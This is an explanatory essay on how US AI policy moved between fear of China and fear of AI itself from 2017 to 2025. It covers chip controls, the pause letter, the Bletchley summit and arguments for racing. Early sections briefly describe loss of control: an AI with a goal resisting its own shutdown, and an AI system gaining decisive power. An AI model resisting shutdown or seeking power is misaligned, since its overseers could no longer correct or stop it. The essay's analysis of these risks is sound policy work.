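# China or AI itself as the greater danger: how the debate shifted from 2017 to 2025

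## How did AI become a contest with China between 2017 and 2022?

Governments have two different fears about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that a rival country might get ahead in it, and for officials in Washington since 2017 that rival has been China. The other is that the technology might do catastrophic harm, whoever builds it. The fear an official puts first shapes whether they want to speed AI companies up or rein them in, and whether they treat Beijing as an opponent or a necessary partner.

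Fear of China usually comes with a race framing, the view that AI development is a contest that either the United States or China will win. The risks of AI itself are harms that do not depend on which country leads, above all catastrophic misuse and a loss of human control. Many people hold both fears. Meyer (2017) described both in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, writing that a sudden leap in AI would put inordinate power in the hands of whoever developed the leading system, or in the hands of the AI. Someone who accepts this can want their own country to develop that system first and still doubt that anyone could control it. The two fears conflict only when they support different policies, for instance when safety requires a slower pace and the rival shows no sign of slowing.

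Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. It doesn't require malice, because a capable system with a goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, which would leave the goal unmet. If its designers got the goal slightly wrong, they may then be unable to fix the mistake.

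In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how the first project to develop superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The reasoning is that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, so a project with a modest head start could pull away before anyone else can respond. The holder could be a government, a company or the AI system, so the idea supports both the fear of China and the fear of AI itself. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay critical of racing, American advocates of a race have in effect adopted Bostrom's concept and ask how the United States can use AI to make its own values dominate the world's future.

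Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this case for racing is self-defeating. They conclude that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about surviving, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of loss of control and of damage to liberal democracy. A country that expects permanent defeat has a motive to attack before its rival finishes, and a country in a hurry has a motive to skimp on safety checks. Someone who doubts that a decisive advantage is possible can reject this argument, but then has much less reason to race.

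### China's plan and Putin's remark

The race framing began in 2017 with events that had little to do with AGI. On July 20, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets in three steps. DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), on August 1. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. It also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

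| Year | Standing of Chinese AI | Size of core AI industry | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | First general laws and norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China the main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | A more comprehensive body of law and ethical norms |

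Most of the State Council's document lists uses for AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts, elder care and policing. But a short passage on military-civilian integration gave American officers real grounds for concern. In it, the State Council asked for AI to support command decisions and defense equipment, and for civilian advances to reach the armed forces quickly.

The plan gives more space to safety than its reputation would suggest. The State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and an early-warning mechanism for AI security. Regulators were to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI "secure and controllable." The State Council also promised to work with other countries to study common problems such as "robot alienation." That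 phrase, which it did not define, is the closest the plan comes to a worry about loss of control. These promises to write rules and study problems are only weak evidence of restraint.

The plan does not mention AGI. One of its many research goals, for systems that blend human and machine intelligence, is learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels," but none of the targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030 depends on it. Yet according to a New Yorker story retold in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project," a claim one official later attributed to salesmanship.

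On September 1, 2017, six weeks after the State Council issued its plan, Vladimir Putin gave the AI contest its slogan. He was speaking at an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region on the first day of the Russian school year, and the organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), mix career advice with patriotism. He told the students that competition between countries is fierce and that some rivals have larger populations and better technology. AI came up only later in the event.

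The familiar line that whoever leads in AI will rule the world comes from the headline of RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), and it is a reasonable paraphrase. In the English version that Meyer quoted from RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster, Putin said that whoever becomes the leader in this sphere "will become the ruler of the world." The headline omits the rest of his remarks. Putin also spoke of threats that are hard to predict. In the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), he adds that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and offers to share Russian know-how with other nations. One can discount the offer, since a country that is well behind has good reason to oppose a monopoly. But none of the quoted remarks concerned China, so they are poor evidence of a US-China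 race.

American analysts used the line anyway. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with it and credits Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics."

### Eric Schmidt's forecast

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt summed up China's AI plan at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. He said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. "The government said that," he added, according to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017).

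The Chinese government had not quite said that. Its 2020 target does amount to catching up, but for 2025 the State Council had written only that some technologies and applications would reach a world-leading level, a much weaker claim than being better than the United States. The timetable was not Schmidt's own forecast either. When asked about the next five years, Schmidt assumed that the American lead would last that long but that China would catch up extremely quickly, so the two might then be level. He found it "hard to see" how China could pass the United States in that time.

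That distinction was lost within the hour, when a State Department official told Schmidt during questions, "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020." Defense One's news report, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), made a stronger claim in its headline than in its text. A month later, CNAS's commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025, although China's aspiration was for 2030, with partial successes on the way.

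Schmidt's aims were fairly conventional. The Trump administration had proposed cutting basic science funding by $4.3 billion, about 13 percent, and was keeping out researchers from countries such as Iran. Schmidt wanted the money restored and the researchers admitted, and compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans into founding NASA. Schmidt did not mind whether the effort came from fear or from a wish to lead, saying, "I don't care how we get there." He disliked the term "arms race" and doubted that limits on exporting AI would work, because the mathematics was already widely known and AI had no equivalent of fissile material, the scarce ingredient of a nuclear bomb.

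Schmidt dismissed the risks of AI itself. When an audience member raised Elon Musk's warnings and the prospect of rival superintelligences, Schmidt assigned the question to "the movie department" and said Musk was not right at all. He also considered regulation premature. Schmidt thus gave priority to Chinese competition as a present problem and treated superintelligence as a problem for later, if ever.

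Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had already objected to this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper dated November 15, 2017. They distinguished an actual race to develop AI from the habit of describing AI development as a race, and warned that either could give developers an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict. A company that believes a rival is about to release a similar system has a reason to test its own for less time, even if the rival is nowhere close. A government that hears its competitor talk of dominance may build up its own program in response, making the race real.

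Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that talk of an AI race reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambitions, but they looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. In 2017 this was an argument about incentives, with no record yet to test it against. Hawks could easily reply that if China really was racing, a change of vocabulary would not stop it. The disagreement then depended on what China was actually doing, which the 2017 plan alone could not settle.

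### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress institutionalized the framing of AI as a race when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the preface to the NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress instructed the commission to examine AI in terms of national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, and trends in international cooperation. Those instructions made it likely from the start that the commission would put competition first.

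Schmidt chaired the commission, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had attended the 2017 speech. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) listed Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon among the other members. Their companies stood to gain from government spending on AI. Fortune (2020) noted that Schmidt, who held a large stake in Alphabet and had invested in AI startups, appeared to be stoking fear of China to create urgency about funding.

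The commission was initially open to some cooperation with China. Its 2019 interim report said that the United States and China should work together on standards for responsible AI, according to Fortune (2019). The commissioners worried about Chinese access to American military technology, but acknowledged warnings from academics and industry that visa restrictions and export controls aimed at China would hurt the US economy.

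By March 2021, when the commission approved a final report of about 750 pages, the tone had hardened. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," Schmidt and Work wrote in the NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. The commissioners judged in the NSCAI's *Chapter 9* that the United States was generally still ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it as the leading center of AI innovation within a decade. Once again the headline went further than the text, with Axios announcing that China "will dominate" unless the United States spent more.

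The commissioners asked for annual non-defense research funding to reach $32 billion by 2026, according to Defense One (2021). By comparison, the White House had said in early 2020 that it would raise non-military AI research to $2 billion a year by 2022. The commissioners also wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and a new White House technology council under the vice president. The summary in the NSCAI's *The Final Report* sets the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips while reviving chip manufacturing at home. A generation is one step in the manufacturing process, and new ones have tended to arrive every two or three years, so this meant a lead of perhaps four to six years.

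The report also has a chapter on trustworthy systems, "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems," which covers reliability, how people and machines work together, testing, leadership and accountability. Another chapter covers autonomous weapons and the need to work with allies and competitors to reduce their dangers. These concerns about AI are serious, but they are mostly those of a military buyer, who needs to know whether a system will work, whether operators will have good reason to trust it, and whether it could start a war by accident. None of the sixteen chapters is about a system that people can no longer correct or stop.

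The NSCAI's report gave cooperation with China a larger place than most accounts of it suggest. The commissioners rejected a full break and proposed "targeted disentanglement," which meant separating the two economies only in sectors that matter for security. The NSCAI's *Chapter 9* (2021) proposes two channels to Beijing. One would be a regular dialogue on science and technology, covering climate change, public health, natural disasters, and disputes over data, standards and intellectual property. The other would be a security dialogue on AI-enabled weapons, including how each side tests and uses them. The commissioners wanted the security dialogue kept separate so that ordinary political quarrels could not interrupt it, but they admitted that China had resisted talks of this kind for nearly a decade.

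Still, the commissioners treated safety and diplomacy as parts of a strategy for winning. They wrote that the United States must "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it," and they wanted to cooperate with China from a position of strength.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Export controls are US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2017, Schmidt had doubted that AI offered anything to control, because he thought it had no equivalent of fissile material. Advanced chips turned out to be close to one. Training large AI models takes many of them, and factories can make them only with highly specialized machines from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries. The commission's 2021 report called for tighter controls on those machines.

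In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department, which issued the rules, gave military and human rights reasons. It said China could use such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to surveil its own population. The department did not publicly cite AGI as a reason.

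At least one of the officials behind the policy, however, had worked on the risks of AI itself as well as on competition with China. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to a few officials who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at the White House science office. It names Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers on technology, and Jason Matheny. Matheny had worked at the NSCAI and, before that, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. A policy that slows a rival's access to computing power can serve both concerns.

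The role that fear of AGI played in the decision is harder to establish. Transformer reports that it was part of the motive, along with the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The article is a critique of the race framing and relies on another outlet for this claim. Its publisher also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for work at CSET. According to Transformer, senior officials became increasingly concerned with AGI only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after the controls. The evidence for an AGI motive in October 2022 comes more from the officials' backgrounds than from the administration's public statements.

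## What happened when warnings about AI itself reached governments in 2023?

OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Two weeks later, a group of researchers and executives called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published their open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

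The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors." If companies did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and independent auditors would enforce them. Other AI research could continue.

The signers warned of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us," and the loss of control of civilization. They described labs as locked in an "out-of-control race," meaning a race between companies. They did not mention China, leaving others to object that a pause could let it catch up.

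Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) reports that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had also signed by March 31. The total later passed 31,000. FLI acknowledged that pranksters had added some false names early on, and that not every real signer agreed with everything in the letter.

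On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their own work, but the new statement committed them to no specific action.

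TechNode (2023) counted three Chinese experts among the first signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement also lists Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. These professors did not represent the Chinese government, but their signatures are evidence that worry about extinction was not limited to the West. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former NSCAI commissioner, also signed.

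### The China objection

The China objection is the argument that slowing or regulating AI at home would hand the lead to China. Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, raised it on the day the pause letter became public. He warned in Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense* that the United States could end up at a "six months to a year disadvantage" unless Beijing showed evidence that it would stop too. But JD Vance, then a Republican senator and later vice president, told Fox News he was "inclined to agree" with Musk and Wozniak about caution, because they knew the industry.

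Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, opposed a pause because it would "simply benefit China," as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). Schmidt had dismissed talk of superintelligence in 2017, but he now thought that concerns about AI "could be understated," and he feared a race to the bottom in which companies release systems they don't understand. His view on policy had hardly changed, and he still wanted the industry to set its own guardrails because he expected any government response to be clumsy.

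At a Senate hearing on April 19, Senator Rounds said that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead," according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). All three witnesses shared his doubts about a pause. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a defense software company, questioned what six months would change. Jason Matheny, the former White House official who by then ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate.

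Matheny did take the risks of AI itself seriously. He worried most about AI that could help develop new cyberweapons and bioweapons, and he thought these would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He told the senators that the best argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to improve their cybersecurity. He also wanted the government to license powerful models, which is much more regulation than most people who raise the China objection will accept.

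In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error," arguing that AI is code that people own and control. He wrote that "the single greatest risk" was that China would win global dominance in AI. As a remedy, he quoted "We win, they lose," Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union.

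Andreessen wrote that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population, "full stop," and linked to the State Council's 2017 plan. Chinese surveillance is real, but the plan is poor evidence for "full stop" because policing is only one of the many uses for AI it lists. Elsewhere in the essay, he argued that nobody can keep AI to themselves, because sellers want as many customers as possible and the underlying mathematics is "like air." If so, any country should find it hard to stay dominant in AI. Andreessen could answer that he worries about Chinese systems spreading abroad with censorship built in, but that worry supports competing for foreign customers much more than it supports rejecting safety rules at home.

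Marc Andreessen said that his AI policy conversations in Washington "go very differently" once someone brings up China, as Mollman reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (2023).

FLI had answered the objection on March 31, before Schmidt or Andreessen made it. Its staff wrote in the FAQ that nobody "wins" by developing AI that is super-powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and that a six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'"

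### How much lead would a pause cost?

The claim about catching up is arithmetic. If a lead is measured by how many months the rival would need to reach the leader's present position, a six-month pause by the leader shortens it by six months, provided the rival keeps working at its usual speed. A twelve-month lead would fall to six months. A three-month lead would disappear halfway through the pause, and a rival that can innovate on its own would then pull ahead.

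| What the rival does during a six-month pause | Leader starts 12 months ahead | Leader starts 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | Leader 6 months ahead | Rival 3 months ahead |
| Continues, but can only copy the leader | Leader 6 months ahead | Level |
| Slows to half speed | Leader 9 months ahead | Level |
| Also pauses | Leader 12 months ahead | Leader 3 months ahead |

FLI was right if the American lead was longer than six months, but its staff did not estimate the lead. According to Ziady, Rounds later said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States measures its lead in "months" and credited tighter chip controls with adding "a few more."

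Rounds had fair grounds to estimate a loss of "six months to a year," because the pause could have lasted longer than six months. The signers had asked for *at least* six, and FLI conceded in its FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer."

The table also depends on questions that nobody had settled in 2023, including whether the rival would slow down. FLI had asked all key actors to pause, so critics who described the United States stopping alone were attacking something it had not proposed. Matheny's point about verification is harder to answer, because a promise to pause is worth little if nobody can check it.

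The effect of a pause on China also depended on how much Chinese labs relied on copying. If they needed American research, chips or stolen models, pausing frontier work in America would slow them too. If American labs used the pause to improve security, it might even protect their lead.

A lead may not be worth having, because if nobody can control the system, the country that builds it first only brings the disaster forward. Andreessen could ignore this problem because he thought loss of control was impossible, but Schmidt had said that the concerns might be understated, so he could not. The best reply available to him is that a lead gives a careful country room to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous and researchers know better what to test for. That only works if the country does slow down, and a lead of a few months would not give it much time.

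### Reports at home and chip controls abroad

At the April hearing, Matheny had asked for strong controls on advanced chips. He had also asked the government to make companies report large training runs under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. Within seven months the Biden administration had done both.

On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department tightened the previous year's chip controls, extending them to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the old limits. On October 30, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies training the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, protections against theft and safety test results. This applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was thought to be more than any public model had needed.

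The order only required a company to report its test results. It gave officials no new power to block a release, even if the results were alarming. The requirement ended in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the order.

The chip rules held China back, and the reports let officials see what American companies were building. Neither measure required an American company to slow down, so the administration could easily pursue both aims without facing the hard choice between a safer pace and a longer lead.

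### The Bletchley summit

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, went further in public than Biden did. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it. He announced a government institute to test AI models, but did not want to rush into regulation.

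Sunak had called a summit on AI safety for November 1 and 2 at Bletchley Park and invited China. Some in his own party objected, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). His predecessor, Liz Truss, was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, quoted by The Independent, she argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Sunak replied in his speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

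China attended the AI Safety Summit and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a joint statement. The statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It named both misuse and "unintended issues of control" as risks.

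The governments made modest promises. They resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop their own risk-based policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They set no limits on any model and accepted that national approaches might differ. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes the declaration as a "statement of intent."

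Truss's objection is much weaker here because the declaration contained so little that China could break. Sunak also claimed too much when he said, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had thought agreement impossible, and that "both were wrong." Agreement on a declaration proved possible, but nobody had tested whether China would accept a limit.

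The more practical agreement came on the second day. Ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies to work together on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. This deal was not binding either, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models the deal covered or when testing would start.

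Accounts conflict about where the Chinese delegation was that day. An Associated Press report, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023), said that China did not attend. But the next day China's science ministry said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had been at a ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was not in the group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that Wu was in closed-door meetings that day. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended on both days but were left out of one public meeting on safety and security. Wu most likely attended at least one private session and had no part in the testing agreement. Britain wanted China to sign the general statement but kept the practical work among allies. The testing group had the same members, without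 China, when it issued another statement in Seoul in May 2024 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024).

### What China asked for

On October 18, 2023, the day after Washington tightened the chip controls, Xi Jinping announced China's own program for governing AI, set out in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, the Chinese government warned of "unpredictable risks" from AI and called for tests graded by level of risk and for AI to stay under human control.

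Much of the rest concerned access. In the version published by China's Ministry of Commerce, China asserted that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This was almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls. China also wanted countries to share AI technology on open-source terms, which Wu repeated at Bletchley. Matheny, however, had told senators that the government should stop companies from freely sharing the most capable models. An American official worried about bioweapons could therefore see the sharing China proposed as a danger in itself.

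At Bletchley, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared a stage with Wu and said that "even as nations compete vigorously," they had to look for global solutions. Her department had issued the new chip rules two weeks earlier.

### From San Francisco to Lima

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The first round came six months later and lasted one day, May 14, 2024, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, helped lead the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

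In Lima on November 16, 2024, the two presidents reached one specific understanding, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify it, and it did not cover the training of frontier models. The NSCAI's 2021 report on how to win the competition had recommended seeking such a commitment from China, so a government could agree to it while still treating AI as a race.

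The warnings of 2023 changed what governments were willing to discuss. Less than three years after the NSCAI's report, which had no chapter on loss of control, the United States and China endorsed a text that mentioned it. In Washington, however, the race framing remained almost as influential as before. No government imposed the moratorium FLI had asked for, and the only federal rules that could seriously slow anyone's AI development were aimed at China.

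## How did the race with China come to dominate US policy by 2025?

In 2024 some of the people most alarmed by AGI concluded that the United States had to build it first. They argued that a country far enough ahead could slow down without losing its lead once the systems became dangerous.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest version of this argument. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that predicted AGI as soon as 2027, according to Lawfare. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

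1. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will quickly improve itself into superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence would pack decades of military progress into a few years. A lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the Gulf War, when it beat Iraq's army in 100 hours on the ground. It might even let the leader disable a rival's nuclear weapons.
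3. China can compete. It can already make usable AI chips, it adds electricity capacity much faster than the United States, and it could steal the rest from poorly guarded American labs.
4. A treaty between closely matched rivals would not hold, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead for a few months.
5. A lead of about two years would let the United States stop for, say, six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems. With a lead of two months, it would not dare.
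6. Once China sees that it can't win, the United States can offer it noninterference and a share of the benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead over China would give the United States time for safety work, whereas Marc Andreessen thought loss of control was impossible. Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is sound, and the same arithmetic applies to the pause letter. Stopping for six months would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months but turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit.

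Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race raises the risk of war also applies to Aschenbrenner's argument, and he conceded that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous." His argument requires China to be both close enough to justify a race and far enough behind to allow a two-year lead. He could answer that the gap depends on security, since American labs are losing their lead by leaking their methods and would keep it if they stopped. But his plan doesn't require the leading country to use its lead for safety work, and a president who believed the lead offered a decisive advantage would be tempted to keep all of it.

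Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, arrived at a similar policy with a different aim. He had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but when he discussed geopolitics in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, his main fear was AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He proposed an "entente strategy," an idea that Transformer traces to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to achieve military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually be better off taking the same deal than continuing to compete.

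In that passage, Amodei argues for a lead as a way to protect democracy, not to buy time for safety work. He made the safety argument the following April in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he suggested that democracies could use part of a lead to learn how their models work.

Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, observed that the entente was gaining traction among national security officials and in the AI safety community. He called it a delusion, because nobody knew how to control the systems the race would produce, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would be a defeat for everyone. Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work would take, since a two-year lead would help a great deal if the problem takes one year to solve but very little if it takes twenty.

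On November 19, 2024, three days after Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, submitted its annual report. The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating" for AI supplies. This is the Pentagon's highest priority rating, and it moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work. The rating draws on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had also used to make companies report their safety tests.

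Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that the country had fallen behind. This is a reasonable way to prepare for an uncertain threat, but it did not rest on evidence that China had a crash program, and it would justify an American one whatever China was doing. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week," an answer about who should have AGI that left open whether anyone could control it.

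### Biden's last week

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its last major chip rule. It created a worldwide licensing system to keep China from obtaining American AI technology through third countries, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025).

Five days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described private interviews with Biden's senior officials. It reported that every background conversation "came back to China" and that officials judged every move and every risk by whether it would keep China from winning. It paraphrased the unnamed officials as saying "Nothing else matters." That is too strong if taken literally, because the same administration had ordered safety reports and held talks with Beijing, but it fits the chip controls, which were by far its toughest AI policy.

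Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was more balanced on the record. He told Axios that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He also thought Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework. Fear of China had therefore reached the top of AI policy before Trump took office, and he then removed most of the safety policy that had accompanied it.

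### DeepSeek and the revoked order

On January 20, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of items. The document's stated purpose covers diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not China.

The same day, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1. According to Transformer, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, soon argued that R1 proved the president right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung" American companies. But DeepSeek cannot have prompted the decision, because Republicans had promised to repeal the order in their platform the previous July. "Hamstrung" also exaggerated the effect of an order whose main requirement for AI developers was to report what they were doing.

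Trump signed a replacement on January 23, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order didn't name China either.

Investors reacted to DeepSeek only on Monday, January 27. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. If good models needed far fewer chips, the companies spending billions on chips might be wasting their money. On Tuesday Chuck Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, said that DeepSeek "makes it all but official: China is catching up," according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

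R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in many written steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built it from V3, a general model the company had released in December. DeepSeek first trained V3 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. It then trained the model further on selected answers and used a final round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. R1 performed about as well at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. Unlike o1, R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run its trained parameters.

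The cost caused the most confusion. Many people heard that R1 had cost under $6 million, but that figure was for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It stated that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, which DeepSeek first disclosed months later, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

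So it was wrong to compare $6 million with an American lab's entire budget. DeepSeek's efficiency was still impressive. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable open-weight model, had needed 30.84 million chip hours, about eleven times as many as V3, and on better chips. Some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. Amodei considered V3 a real achievement, but roughly what one should expect given how quickly the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling.

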